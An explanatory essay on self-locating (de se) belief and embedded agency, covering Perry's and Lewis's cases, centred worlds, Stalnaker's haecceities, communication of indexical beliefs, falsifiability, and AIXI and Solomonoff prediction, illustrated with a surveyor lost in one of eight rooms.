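# Self-locating belief and the limits of an agent's representation of itself

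## An agent that belongs to the world it describes

Self-locating beliefs are beliefs about who, where or when one is, rather than about what the world is like. Philosophers also call them beliefs *de se*, Latin for "about oneself". "It rained in Vienna on 3 May 1928" describes the world, and a person in any place and any later year can believe it. Someone who believes "It is raining here" also believes something about their own place and time. The subject belongs to epistemology, the study of knowledge and justified belief. Much of the present discussion goes back to papers that the American philosophers John Perry and David Lewis published between 1977 and 1979.

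An agent is anything that receives observations, forms beliefs and acts. It usually keeps a model of the world, and it is also part of that world. For example, a robot that models a warehouse takes up floor space in the warehouse. Its model therefore has to describe the robot and give its position, and it will probably leave something out.

### A surveyor in one of eight rooms

A surveyor wakes in one of eight rooms along a corridor and does not remember how she got there. She is holding a complete floor plan of the building, which shows three red rooms and five white ones. Apart from their colour, the rooms look alike from the inside. She memorises the plan before looking at the walls, but she still does not know which room she is in.

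She does not know which room she is in. The plan has no "you are here" arrow, and adding more detail about the eight rooms would not supply one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) retells a case of Perry's with the same structure. Rudolf Lingens, an amnesiac lost in the Stanford library, reads a biography of himself and a detailed account of the library, but still cannot tell that he is Lingens or that he is in aisle five on floor six. "Location" therefore has to include who one is and what time it is, as well as which room one is in.

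The plan also leaves out the surveyor. She could pencil herself in as a small figure, but the figure would be holding a plan, that plan would need a smaller figure on it, and at some point she would have to stop drawing. *Embedded World-Models*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on the theory of AI, remarks that an agent cannot fit inside its own head. The plan also omits other facts about her, such as how far she can walk before she tires, or whether she misreads plans when nervous. These facts matter because what happens next in the building depends partly on what she does.

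Finally, the plan may omit parts of the building. She has taken the draughtsman's word that it is complete. If there is a sealed cellar under the fourth room, the possibility has never occurred to her. Philosophers call this unawareness, and it differs from giving a possibility a low probability.

Closing one of these gaps leaves the others open. An arrow on the plan would show her which room she is in, but it would not reveal the cellar. Adding the cellar to the plan would not help her work out where she is, and might add a ninth place where she could be. She would also notice each gap in a different way. If she lacks her position, she knows every route to the exit but cannot pick one. She notices a poor description of herself when she does something she would not have predicted. She notices an omission, if at all, when she meets something that does not fit any room on the plan.

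The plan is a third-person description. It singles out no one, so a colleague across town could hold an identical copy and believe every line of it. The surveyor takes the first-person standpoint when she reasons from what she observes and can do, starting with the colour in front of her and the door she can open. Both descriptions concern the same building, but they have different uses. The colleague can learn by telephone that the surveyor is in a red room, but only the surveyor can use "I am in a red room" to choose a door.

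### Possible worlds and degrees of belief

A possible world is a complete way things might be. An agent's world-model is the set of possible worlds it considers, together with the weight it gives each. Before she had the plan, the surveyor might have considered hundreds of buildings, some all white, some with a tower. If she fully trusts the plan, she considers only one layout. On a common account, a proposition such as "three of the rooms are red" is the set of possible worlds in which it is true.

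The weights are credences, or degrees of belief, from 0 to 1. Bayesian epistemology studies how credences ought to fit together and change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* sets out two core norms that most Bayesians accept, stated for possibilities that exclude one another and together cover every case. The first norm requires that the credences in these possibilities are never negative and sum to 1. The second is Bayesian updating. When evidence arrives, the agent drops her credence in every possibility that conflicts with it to zero, then multiplies the remaining credences by a common factor so that they again sum to 1. Updating preserves ratios, so if the agent was twice as confident in one possibility as in another, and the evidence fits both, she remains twice as confident afterwards.

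Suppose that the surveyor starts with a credence of 1/8 in each room. She looks up and sees red. The five white rooms drop to zero, and her credence in each red room becomes

(1/8) ÷ (1/8 + 1/8 + 1/8) = 1/3.

The even starting probability of 1/8 was an assumption, not something the updating rule supplied, and Bayesians disagree about what could justify such an assumption. Her observation taught her nothing about the building, since she already knew about the three red rooms. Her eight possibilities are eight positions in a single world. A set of possible worlds cannot distinguish them, so the usual solution is to use centred worlds, each of which is a possible world with an individual and a time marked in it.

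Now suppose the walls are green. The surveyor's credence in each of the eight rooms drops to zero, so rescaling would require dividing by zero. Updating redistributes credence among the possibilities an agent already has but cannot add new ones. In practice, she would start to suspect that the plan is wrong or the lamp is tinted, but she has to bring in those possibilities from outside the calculation.

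### Agents outside and inside their environment

Many theories of rational belief and choice describe an agent that never meets these difficulties. In *Embedded Agency*, an informal survey of open problems, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) contrast such an agent, Alexei, with Emmy, who is part of the world she acts on. Alexei is playing a video game, which he observes only through the screen and affects only through the controller. His mind is large enough to hold every game he might be playing, so he is uncertain only about which one it is. He never has to think about himself, because he is not in the game. Emmy is inside the environment she is trying to change, and her choice of action is one more fact about it.

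AIXI, a model of an ideal agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, is Alexei's mathematical counterpart. It considers every computer program that could be producing its observations. A program that is ℓ bits long receives the weight 2^−ℓ, so each extra bit halves the weight, and AIXI discards any program that fails to reproduce the observations so far. It then takes the action with the highest expected reward under these weights. AIXI considers only computable environments but is itself uncomputable, since no program could carry out its whole calculation. Demski and Garrabrant call such agents "dualistic" because they stand outside their environment and are made of a different and more powerful kind of stuff.

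An embedded agent is an agent that is a physical part of the world it models. Demski and Garrabrant give four marks of one:

- It has no well-defined input and output channels.
- It is smaller than its environment.
- It can reason about itself and improve itself.
- It consists of the same kind of parts as its environment.

They add that the four are entangled. The surveyor has all of them. Her lamp warms the room whose temperature she is measuring, so she cannot cleanly separate observing from acting, and the brain she uses to read the plan is one of the objects in the building.

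Alexei has none of the surveyor's gaps. He has no position in the game to find and no self in it to describe, and the true game is always among those he considers. This last condition is called realizability, which means that the agent's model gives the true environment some weight from the start. An embedded agent cannot take realizability for granted. Its model cannot hold every detail of a world larger than itself, but the model can still be true, as a floor plan can be true of a building. As MIRI points out, such an agent might know the true physics and the initial conditions but be able to work out the consequences only very roughly.

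### Solipsism and scepticism

An account of the world that starts from the first-person standpoint can sound like a first step toward solipsism. The word "solipsism" covers several claims, all of them different from scepticism.

Metaphysical solipsism is the claim that only one's own mind exists. Fumerton (2005), in *Solipsism*, observes that it is easiest to state in the first person, as "I am the only existing thing", and that if two people endorse it, both are wrong. A surveyor who held this view would deny that there is a corridor behind the door, and if she held the full form of the view, she would also deny that the door exists.

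Methodological solipsism is a procedure in which an agent builds its account of the world from its own experience, without claiming that nothing else exists. Pihlström's *Two kinds of methodological solipsism* associates it with the philosopher Rudolf Carnap and, more generally, with the whole tradition of epistemology after Descartes. Carnap's 1928 book, the *Aufbau*, is a clear example. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap*, he took as his basic elements momentary slices of one subject's total stream of experience. From these he aimed to define physical objects, then other people's minds, then cultural matters such as a society's religion. He chose this basis so that the order of the definitions would match the order in which one comes to know things. He recommended other bases for other purposes, such as subatomic particles, which might serve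 better for stating empirical laws simply. Since he was willing to change the starting point, he was plainly not claiming that one subject's experience is all there is.

The term has a second, potentially misleading use. The philosophers Hilary Putnam and Jerry Fodor applied it to the thesis that a person's psychological states depend entirely on what is inside the person. An agent can build a model from its own experience without holding this view about the nature of mental states. Fumerton finds the older use more natural, but calls the older idea "epistemological solipsism" to avoid confusion. He holds that it does not entail metaphysical solipsism, though he sees a danger that someone who starts from appearances will be unable to reason beyond them.

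Scepticism is the claim that we lack knowledge or justified belief about some domain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skepticism* defines a sceptic about a field as someone who holds that suspending judgement is the only justified attitude towards its propositions. The field can be wide or narrow. The entry's "Humean" sceptic doubts only what we infer non-deductively, such as that the sun will come out tomorrow. The "Cartesian" sceptic doubts everything about the external world, and the "Pyrrhonian" doubts every proposition. A surveyor could also be a sceptic only about her own location, sure of the building but convinced that no one could be justified in any view about which room she is in.

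The three claims have different implications for the corridor. The metaphysical solipsist asserts that it does not exist. The Cartesian sceptic suspends judgement about whether it exists, and so cannot consistently be a metaphysical solipsist, because "there is no corridor" is a judgement about the external world. The methodological solipsist has decided only where to begin, and may end up confident that the corridor exists. Scepticism also differs from unawareness because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, suspending judgement is an attitude. A surveyor who has never thought of a cellar has no attitude towards it, and so is not suspending judgement about it.

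### What "testable" means

A claim is testable if some possible observation would count for or against it. The idea comes from *Language, Truth and Logic*, in which the British philosopher Ayer applied this test to supposed statements of fact. The observation only has to be possible in principle. When Ayer wrote, in the 1930s, no rocket could take anyone to look at the far side of the moon, but he knew what he would have to see there to decide whether it had mountains.

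The observation does not have to be decisive either. Ayer rejected conclusive proof as a standard because a law such as "arsenic is poisonous" covers an unlimited number of cases, and no finite series of observations can establish it with certainty. He also rejected conclusive refutation, because one can always suppose that the circumstances of the observation were not what they seemed, as when the surveyor who sees green walls attributes the color to the lamp. The observation only has to make the claim more or less probable, which in terms of credences means that it would give the agent reason to raise or lower its credence in the claim.

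Ayer also argued that a claim is literally senseless if it fails this test and is not true by definition. That is a theory of meaning, and the notion of testability does not depend on it. A claim that no observation bears on might still be meaningful, and even true, but an agent cannot check it by looking. Suppose the surveyor suspects that there is a hidden space behind the north wall. She can measure the building from outside and from inside, and a difference larger than the thickness of the walls would be evidence of the space. If she suspects instead that the building has a part no observation could ever reveal, neither her tape measure nor anything else can help her find out whether she is right.

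### The steps of the task

Someone building or judging a world-model for an embedded agent first adds the agent's position to the description of the world. They then connect the model to what the agent observes and does, and assign credences to the places where the agent might be. Next, they describe the agent itself in as much detail as its size allows, and note which questions about itself it cannot settle. They also have to leave some credence for what the model omits, and state this in a way that an observation could bear on. Finally, they compare the description of the agent with its behaviour.

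## Adding one's own position to a description of the world

A complete third-person description gives an agent only conditional instructions. The surveyor knows the way out from each of the eight rooms, but to use any of these routes she also needs a belief such as "I am in room four". Philosophers disagree about what kind of belief this is and how to represent it.

### The messy shopper and the two gods

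In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*, Perry (1979) recalls following a trail of sugar round a supermarket counter, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to tell him he was making a mess. The trail grew thicker with each lap. Eventually Perry realised that he was the shopper he was chasing, stopped, and rearranged the sack in his own cart.

Perry's behaviour changed because his beliefs did, but it is hard to say which belief was new. He had believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess. "John Perry is making a mess" looks like a better candidate, but only if we assume he knew he was John Perry. If he had thought he was Charles de Gaulle, "de Gaulle is making a mess" would have explained his stopping just as well. A longer description, such as "the only bearded philosopher in a Safeway west of the Mississippi", has the same problem, and it might not even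 be true of him, since he could have shaved and forgotten. Perry also imagines seeing a shopper with a leaking sack in mirrors at the ends of the counter. He points at the reflection and says, truly, "He is making a mess." He now has a belief about the right man, but he walks faster instead of stopping.

Indexicals are words such as "I", "here" and "now", whose reference depends on who utters them, where and when. Perry called the "I" in "I am making a mess" essential because replacing it with another term for him leaves his behaviour unexplained. Other indexicals can be essential too. A professor who knows that his meeting starts at noon is still sitting in his office at noon, and gets up only when he believes that it starts now. A hiker who wrote a guidebook knows the best way out from Gilmore Lake, but he stands beside it, lost, until he believes that this is Gilmore Lake.

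The shopper might have been ignorant of many things, but Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, described two gods who lack only one kind of knowledge. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Both know exactly which possible world they live in and every fact about it, including these, but neither knows which of the two gods he is. Lewis suggested that they might see every part of their world equally well, and so be unable to tell where they were looking from.

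Both cases make trouble for what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the Simple Picture. On this picture, to believe something is to stand in a relation to a proposition, and a proposition is true or false of a whole world, never true for one inhabitant and false for another. The argument from ignorance runs as follows:

1. An adequate account of belief will include, for each god, some state that he is not in and whose absence is a kind of ignorance.
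2. Each god already believes every true proposition about his world, so his ignorance is not a failure to believe a proposition.
3. Therefore, an adequate account of belief needs states other than believing propositions.

The argument works only in strange cases. An ordinary amnesiac probably has a description that he thinks fits only him, such as "the bearded man in plaid reading this biography". If he learned that the bearded man in plaid was in aisle five, he would know where he was. To rule out this kind of inference, philosophers have to invent gods with unusual eyesight or two amnesiacs with identical experiences, and our intuitions about such cases may be poor evidence.

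The argument from difference avoids this weakness. In another of Perry's cases, a bear attacks one of two hikers, called John and David in the encyclopedia entry. John, the victim, curls into a ball, while David runs for help.

1. There is an important difference between John's state of belief and David's.
2. John and David believe all the same relevant propositions, including that a bear is attacking John and not David.
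3. Therefore, some important states of belief are not states of believing propositions, and a difference in these states can explain why the hikers act differently.

The example is ordinary, except perhaps in how much the hikers agree on. The argument also applies to desire. If Ann wants to lead and Bob wants to follow, they want different things, even though both prefer the worlds in which Ann leads and Bob follows.

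People can also be in similar states while believing different propositions. In Perry's example, a deranged man called Heimson thinks that he is David Hume. Both men would say "I wrote the *Treatise*", but only Hume would be right. What they have in common cannot be belief in a single proposition, since they live in the same world and the proposition would be true for both or for neither.

### Three ways to represent the missing information

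Lewis changed what is believed. On his account the content of a belief is a property, which the believer ascribes to himself. Equivalently, it is a set of centred worlds, written here as triples of world, time and individual. Let *W* be the gods' world and *t* the present moment, and call the god on the tallest mountain A and the god on the coldest mountain B. Two centred worlds are open to each god:

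- ⟨*W*, *t*, A⟩, in which the marked individual throws manna
- ⟨*W*, *t*, B⟩, in which the marked individual throws thunderbolts

The world is the same in both, so no fact about *W* can eliminate either. "Someone throws manna from the tallest mountain" holds at both, but "I throw manna" holds only at the first, so a god who learned it would discard the second.

An ordinary belief about the world becomes a special case, a set of centred worlds that contains, for any given world, either all of its centres or none. An agent's beliefs about the world and about its own place in it can therefore share one space of possibilities, and so can its desires. But these contents are true or false only for someone. Turner, in *Fitting Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, describes propositions as depicting the world from nowhere, and properties as depicting it from the subject's perspective. Hume and Heimson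 ascribe the same property to themselves, so on Lewis's account they believe the same thing, although we would not say that they agree. A belief such as "It is not yet noon" also becomes false as the day passes, which complicates the rule for updating credences.

Perry kept the existing account of propositions but distinguished the proposition a person believes from the state of believing it. Everyone who is ready to say "I am making a mess" is in the same belief state, which leads each of them to check their own cart, but each believes a different proposition, about a different person. The state and the situation together determine the proposition. The philosopher David Kaplan's theory treats indexical sentences in the same way, with the meaning of "I" being a rule that takes the context and returns the speaker. Perry had also considered contents that are true or false at a person and a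 time, but decided that they did not solve the problem, because another shopper could also believe that "I am making a mess" is true for Perry at that moment and have no reason to look in his own cart. Lewis can reply that ascribing a property to oneself is different from believing that it is true of somebody.

On this account, god A can find out who he is by coming to believe an old proposition in a new way, without believing any new one. Perry can also describe keeping track of time. The professor believes the same thing of noon throughout, but moves from "The meeting will begin" to "The meeting is beginning" and "The meeting has begun", and the appropriate action changes from preparation to movement to apology. But explaining what an agent does now requires knowing its belief states as well as the propositions it believes, and Perry admitted that he had not even sketched a full account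 of those states.

The American philosopher Robert Stalnaker tried to explain self-locating belief using only ordinary propositions. In his view, someone who does not know who he is does not know which world is actual. Schwarz's *Stalnaker on self-location* reconstructs the account using haecceities. A thing's haecceity is the property of being that very thing, distinct from all its qualities. Besides *W*, there is a world *V* that is exactly like it except that the gods have swapped places, with A on the coldest mountain and B on the tallest. God A is A in both worlds, but he cannot tell which one he is in. If he learns that *V* is not actual, he knows that he throws manna. Stalnaker rejects Lewis's description of the case because, on his account, gods who knew exactly which world was theirs would also know who they were.

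Even so, once both gods have ruled out *V*, they believe the same proposition, yet A places himself on the tallest mountain and B on the coldest. Stalnaker accepts this, and holds that we must know who the believer is to tell from the belief where he thinks he is. He also has to assume that each agent is certain of its own haecceity. The advantage of his account is that speaker and hearer can believe exactly the same thing, and the standard updating rule does not have to change.

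Schwarz doubts that Stalnaker's proposal has this advantage. Suppose I tell you that I was born in New Jersey. If you do not know my haecceity, you learn only that whoever is talking to you was born there, which is not the proposition I expressed. So Stalnaker has to assume that hearers know other people's haecceities. But if we know the haecceity of everyone we can think about, we end up with contradictory beliefs. A man might believe that the inventor of the zip was Hungarian, and that the American who filed a certain patent was not, without realising that they are the same person. He would then believe of one haecceity both that its bearer was Hungarian and that he was not. Schwarz concludes that no amount of such knowledge would suit Stalnaker's purposes, and prefers centred worlds. Weber, in *Indexical Beliefs and Communication*, also argues that the proposal fails.

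Milano (2018), in *De Se Beliefs and Centred Uncertainty*, defends Lewis's account by looking at how people reason when they are lost. In what she calls the pathfinder mode, one uses facts about the world to work out one's own position, as the surveyor does when she combines the plan with the red walls around her. In the cartographer mode, one uses one's own position to work out facts about the world. If the surveyor did not trust the plan, for example, the red walls would be evidence about the building. Milano argues that only Lewis's account is compatible with both modes.

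### Communication between agents with different centres

A speaker who says "Lead has atomic number 82" can pass her belief on to the hearer unchanged, but self-locating beliefs can't always be shared this way. When the surveyor says "I am in a red room" over the telephone, her colleague across town should not start believing that *he* is in a red room. Similarly, someone who tells Lingens "You are Rudolf Lingens" wants him to form a belief that the speaker does not and should not share. Perry faces this difficulty as well as Lewis, because the hearer should not copy the speaker's belief state either.

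The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts the responses into three main groups. On a *recentring* account, the hearer adopts a different but related belief. The colleague, for example, comes to believe "The person speaking to me is in a red room". *Decentring* accounts keep the delivery model but allow people to deliver only uncentred beliefs, such as "The surveyor is in a red room". Each party then works out what that belief means for them. This requires every self-locating belief to have an uncentred equivalent, given what the believer is certain of, and critics doubt that one is always available. *Restriction* accounts allow people to deliver a self-locating belief only when both parties can truly hold it. Two people in the same room can share the belief "It's getting hot in here" this way, but two people talking by telephone can't.

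An agent that receives a report from another agent cannot simply copy the sender's centred beliefs into its own world-model. It has to recentre them first, which requires representing how it is related to the sender. If it has that relation wrong, a true report will give it a false belief.

Caie and Ninan (2025), in *First-Person Propositions*, argue that the problem counts against treating the contents of belief as properties at all. They ask what it takes for two people to agree. If contents are propositions, the two simply need to believe the same one. If contents are properties, believing the same content is not enough, as Hume and Heimson show. It is also not enough that the two beliefs could never differ in truth value. If Heimson and a man called Marcus both think "I am Hume", both are wrong in every possible world, but they still disagree about who Hume is.

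Caie and Ninan prove that any definition of agreement will have an unwelcome consequence. They assume that communication succeeds only if the hearer knows, of some content, that believing it would mean agreeing with the speaker. They also assume that agreeing beliefs have the same truth value, and that a person agrees with their own belief only by believing that same content. Suppose that, for all Lingens knows, he is Lauben, another amnesiac in the actual world, or Harold, a third amnesiac in a different world *w*. Lauben believes "I am either Lauben in the actual world or Harold in *w*". What could Lingens believe to agree with Lauben?

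- If he picks a content different from Lauben's, he fails in the case where he is Lauben, because he would be disagreeing with himself.
- If he picks the same content, he fails in the case where he is Harold in *w*, because it would be true of him there but false of Lauben.

Lingens cannot exclude either case, so there is no content that he knows would do. Yet it seems that Lauben could simply tell him.

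A defender of properties could reply that Lingens only has to know that he agrees with *the man speaking to him*, whoever that is. Caie and Ninan address this version with a further case, in which Lingens knows who he is but not whether the man telling him "I am tired" is Lauben or Harold. For this case they require agreeing beliefs to have the same truth value in every possible world. No content can match both the claim that Lauben is tired and the claim that Harold is, since in some worlds only one of them is tired, so again Lingens cannot know how to agree.

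This second result is easier to resist. The hearer's belief "The man speaking to me is tired" matches the speaker's belief in every world where the conversation takes place, though not in worlds where the two never meet, and a hearer hardly needs more. Caie and Ninan derive the stronger requirement from the premise that if two beliefs agree, they agree necessarily, but a recentring theorist has a reason to deny that premise. The rival view also needs an explanation of how Lingens identifies the proposition behind "I am tired" when he does not know who is speaking. Schwarz raised the same problem for Stalnaker.

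Caie and Ninan do not deny that people have distinctively first-personal beliefs. They offer two accounts of the propositions involved. On the simpler one, when Lingens believes "I am tired" he believes the proposition that Lingens is tired. But then "I am Lingens" is the proposition that Lingens is Lingens, which is necessarily true, and since they assume that agents believe all such truths, nobody could fail to know who they are. They therefore lean towards an account with additional propositions. Each individual has a first-personal way of being presented, written *I*<sub>A</sub> for god A, and it is a further question whom it picks out. Their world *W* then divides into two finer possibilities:

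- *W*, with *I*<sub>A</sub> = A and *I*<sub>B</sub> = B
- *W*, with *I*<sub>A</sub> = B and *I*<sub>B</sub> = A

God A can know every ordinary fact about *W* without knowing which of these is the case. *I*<sub>A</sub> and *I*<sub>B</sub> pick out different individuals in every possibility, so if both gods believed "I am A", their beliefs would contradict each other, which is the right result. The account explains the ignorance of Lewis's gods without making truth relative to a believer. But it adds first-person propositions that no ordinary description of the world settles, and one may wonder whether reality contains anything for them to be about.

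### Whether indexicals are essential

Some philosophers think self-locating belief never posed a special problem. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, in *The Inessential Indexical*, and Ofra Magidor, in "The Myth of the De Se", hold that the famous cases are instances of an older puzzle of Gottlob Frege's, in which someone knows one thing under two names. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Cappelen and Dever rewrote the supermarket story so that the shopper is looking for Clark Kent, to tell him that he is making a mess, but keeps passing Superman. When the shopper realises that Superman is Clark Kent, he stops searching and tells Superman to clean up. This story has the same structure as the original, but the belief that changes the shopper's behaviour has no "I" in it.

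This is a reasonable objection to Lewis's revision of content. If we already need some device to explain beliefs about "Superman" and "Clark Kent", we can try it on "I" and "John Perry" before inventing another. It is a weaker objection to the claim that self-locating beliefs form a distinct kind. Suppose that people believe propositions under guises, so that someone can believe something of Superman under one guise but not under another. The messy shopper then comes to believe a proposition he already believed, but under a new guise, which is neither a description nor a demonstrative such as "that man".

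Cappelen and Dever also deny that self-locating beliefs are needed to explain action. They imagine a god who thinks "The door is closed" and thereby closes it, without representing itself. They explain the actions of ordinary agents by what each agent is able to do. When Mike and his friend Andy both believe that Mike's trousers are on fire, and both want Mike to drop to the floor and roll, Mike is the one who acts because he is the one who can make Mike drop.

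Ability explains the difference between Mike and Andy fairly well, but not the change in Perry, who could have reached into his own cart at any point during the chase. To explain why he did so only at the end, Cappelen and Dever would have to return to guises, and the guise that matters is the one connected to his own hands. Ruth Millikan had made a related point in 1990. An agent could do without the word "I" if it had a private name for itself and used that name in all and only its self-locating thoughts. On this picture, the agent would still need the name to have its special role.

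In *Are There Essential Indexicals?*, Perry (2022) complains that many critics misread him. He had claimed that an indexical can be essential for conveying information. Jane tells her office-mate Fred that the committee meets at noon, glances at her watch, says "The meeting starts now" and runs. Both statements pick out the same time, but only the one with "now" explains to Fred why she is leaving. Perry says he never claimed that Jane needed a mental word for "now". Perception informs an agent about its own current surroundings without any mental label. A man who sees a full mug in front of him can reach for it and drink, and the same movement would work for anyone with a mug in the same position.

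On this reply, the sceptics about inner vocabulary are right about a good deal. The surveyor can duck under a low beam without any belief about which room she is in, because her eyes and legs are in the same place. The problem arises when she wants to act on information that did not reach her from where she stands, such as a floor plan, because she then needs an explicit belief about her position.

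### How a missing centre shows in behaviour

Perry suggests giving the lost hiker a true-or-false exam before and after he works out where he is. His answers to sentences such as "Mount Tallac is higher than the Maggie Peaks" would be the same both times, and the same as if he had taken the exam at home in Berkeley. His answers would change only for sentences such as "That is Gilmore Lake in front of me." An examiner who asks an agent only about the world can therefore give it full marks without discovering that it doesn't know where it is.

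An agent with a wrong centre behaves differently from an agent with none. Perry's example is Rip Van Winkle, who wakes after twenty years in the same belief state he fell asleep in and thinks he is still a young man. He acts without hesitation, but his actions suit a time that has passed, and his mistake becomes apparent when events don't go as he expects. An agent that lacks a centre is more likely to stand still or go looking for somebody else.

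Suppose Lingens, still lost in the Stanford library, reads that a bookcase in aisle five is about to fall on Rudolf Lingens. He believes it, wishes the man no harm, can walk, and knows that anyone in aisle five should leave by the north end. He may set off to warn Lingens, but he has no more reason to leave aisle five than any other aisle. Further facts about Lingens, such as his height or date of birth, will not help unless he already takes them to be facts about himself. If a librarian calls out "You are Lingens, and this is aisle five", he will leave by the north end.

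## Building a model outward from observations and actions

Lingens could act on what he had read about aisle five only after the librarian linked the description to him. A model builder can describe the world first and add such links at the end. Critical agential ontology ("ontology" here means an account of what there is) instead starts from an agent that receives observations, thinks and acts. It treats everything else as a conjecture open to criticism. The approach draws heavily on the philosopher Karl Popper, who saw scientific theories as conjectures that observation could refute but never prove.

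A claim is falsifiable for an agent if, were the claim false, the agent could adopt some policy that would reveal this. A policy is a rule for choosing actions based on the agent's observations so far. Falsifiability is stricter than testability because the observation has to refute the claim, not just make it less probable. Ayer worried that one can always blame the circumstances rather than the claim. Critical agential ontology can address this worry by stating the relevant circumstances separately, as bridge conditions. A bridge condition links something in the world-model to what the agent observes or does, and an observation refutes a claim only if the bridge condition holds.

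### From actions to physical laws

Suppose the surveyor finds a switch on the wall and conjectures, "If I press this switch, I will immediately see the light go out." If she is wrong, pressing the switch will show it. The claim is only about her own action and observation, so it needs hardly any bridge beyond her ability to tell what she did and what she saw.

She can also join several such claims together: the left switch puts out the light, and the right switch rings a bell. If the joint claim is false, then one of its halves is false, and pressing that switch would refute it. She might have time to press only one switch and choose the wrong one, so a false claim can be falsifiable and still survive her test. (A prediction of her own action, such as "I will press the left switch", is a special case, because she can refute it whenever she likes.)

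To get beyond her own observations, an agent needs a bridge condition. For example, suppose a computer terminal accepts a whole number and answers "true" or "false", and she conjectures that some function *f* gives "true" for every number. If she is wrong, there is a number she could type to get the answer "false". But that answer is evidence about *f* only if the terminal is computing *f*, which is the bridge condition. The condition also specifies which function she means, since she has no other way to pick it out.

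Causal claims also need a bridge condition for actions. "If the match is struck, it will light immediately" is falsifiable for an agent who can strike the match and see whether it is alight. The bridge condition is that a certain movement of her hand strikes the match, and that what she sees shows the state of the match. An agent with no means of getting the match struck cannot refute the claim. This account therefore defines causation by what an agent could do. It is close to the computer scientist Judea Pearl's theory, which analyses causal claims in terms of what would happen if someone intervened to set a variable to a chosen value.

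Physical laws come next. The surveyor chooses a starting height in whole millimetres and an object falls from it. A camera records the object's height every millisecond, to the nearest millimetre, and she reads the results afterwards on a printout. If gravity is constant at 9.8 m/s², an object released at 2,000 mm should fall ½ × 9.8 × 0.1² = 0.049 metres, or 49 mm, in the first 100 milliseconds, so the printout should show 1,951 mm then. A reading of 1,930 mm would refute the law, provided the camera, clock and printer work and the object started where she put it.

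In this way, she can refute only the limited law that gravity is constant for every starting height this apparatus allows, to the precision of the camera. She cannot test whether gravity is constant on the far side of the galaxy. She may still believe that it is, because the approach allows beliefs she cannot falsify. But under this approach, her experiments do not determine exactly what those beliefs mean.

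### Whether the agent runs on a particular computer

Suppose the agent is a program, and it suspects that a computer C is running it. C has a memory, an internal state, a sensor input and a motor output, and it logs all four for the agent to consult later. The agent can begin with a claim that does not mention itself, such as that C follows a certain set of rules. If the log shows a state that does not follow from the previous one by those rules, the claim is false. The agent cannot check what C would do in states that C never reaches.

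"I effectively run on C" goes further. Either of the following would refute it:

- There is a policy and a time *t* such that, if the agent follows the policy, it observes O at *t* but C receives a different input.
- There is a policy and a time *t* such that, if the agent follows the policy, it takes action A at *t* but C produces a different output.

The bridge condition is that the log is accurate and that the agent can translate C's input and output into its own terms, for example by knowing which voltage corresponds to seeing red. The match also has to hold for every policy the agent could adopt. A machine playing back a recording might match the agent all day by luck, but it would have stopped matching if the agent had acted differently. Since the agent follows only one policy, it can refute the claimed match but never prove it.

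The word "effectively" is needed because running on C might involve more than matching inputs and outputs. An agent can suppose without contradiction that it effectively runs on two computers at once, so the construction allows for identical copies without requiring that one of them be the real agent. If the agent wires up a circuit in the morning that will override C's output at noon, its choice at noon no longer affects what C does, so it effectively runs on C except at noon.

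### Starting from physics instead

Gary Drescher works in the opposite order in *Good and Real* (2006). He starts with a deterministic universe and asks which things in it make choices. He answers that a machine makes choices if we can judge its actions by how well they serve its goals. Most decision theories follow the same order. They use physics to determine what would have happened if an agent had acted otherwise, use that to define an action's consequences, and then define an agent as something that selects actions for their consequences.

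One reason to start with the agent is that our reasons for believing any physical theory come from observations, many of them made in experiments that somebody had to carry out. A theory with no connection to observation would explain none of these observations. Someone who starts with physics has to add the connection later and can easily forget to, as with the floor plan that has no arrow.

One argument for starting with physics is that a physical description treats all agents alike and can include times when there were none. The agent-first construction so far includes only one agent, and it still has to explain what it would mean for another to exist. It also takes the agent's ability to act as given, which makes it hard to ask where that ability came from.

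Defenders of the agent-first order sometimes add that falsifiability is subjective, because an experimental result refutes nothing until some thinking process observes it. A critic can reply that this does not follow, since "subjective" does not mean "done by an agent". Somebody has to read a thermometer, but the temperature does not depend on who reads it. It seems right to say that an agent's situation affects which claims it can test but not whether those claims are true. A prisoner with tied hands cannot test the claim about the match, but it is as true for him as for his guard. Even his inability to test it is an objective fact about his relation to the match, just as one train's speed relative to another is.

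The same critic points out that "basic" has more than one meaning. Observation and action may come first in the order in which we learn things, as Carnap thought experience did, while physics comes first in the order in which things depend on one another. A builder who accepts both orders can use the first to decide how to test a model and the second to decide what to put in it. Proponents of critical agential ontology still disagree, because they think agency is basic in the second sense too, but the two sides expect the same results from every experiment.

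### Solomonoff prediction and AIXI

The best-known mathematical version of reasoning from one's own observations is Solomonoff prediction, which goes back to a 1964 paper by Ray Solomonoff. Like AIXI, the predictor gives a program of ℓ bits a weight of 2^−ℓ, and it uses these weights to predict the next symbol. If only two programs fit the observations, one 10 bits long and the other 12, the shorter has four times the weight. If they predict different next symbols, the predictor assigns a credence of 4/5 to the shorter program's prediction and 1/5 to the other.

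With enough data, this works very well. Suppose a program generates a sequence of 0s and 1s with no randomness. According to *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), the number of wrong predictions can't exceed a fixed multiple of the length of the shortest program that generates the sequence. The choice of programming language changes the total only by a constant.

AIXI adds actions. Write *a*₁ for its first action and *e*₁ for the percept that follows, which consists of an observation and a reward. AIXI's weight for a series of percepts, given a series of actions, is (up to a constant factor)

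ξ(*e*₁…*e*ₜ ‖ *a*₁…*a*ₜ) = Σ 2^−ℓ(*p*),

where the sum runs over every program *p* that returns *e*₁…*e*ₜ when it receives *a*₁…*a*ₜ as input. A program has to produce each percept before it reads any later action.

The programs in the sum must predict everything to the left of the double bar, given the actions to its right. AIXI therefore models its stream of inputs but not whatever chooses the actions. In terms of the surveyor's steps, each of its hypotheses is a very long list of claims of the form "if I do this, I will observe that". A hypothesis may contain a detailed simulation of a universe, computers included, but it cannot represent one of those computers as the source of the actions.

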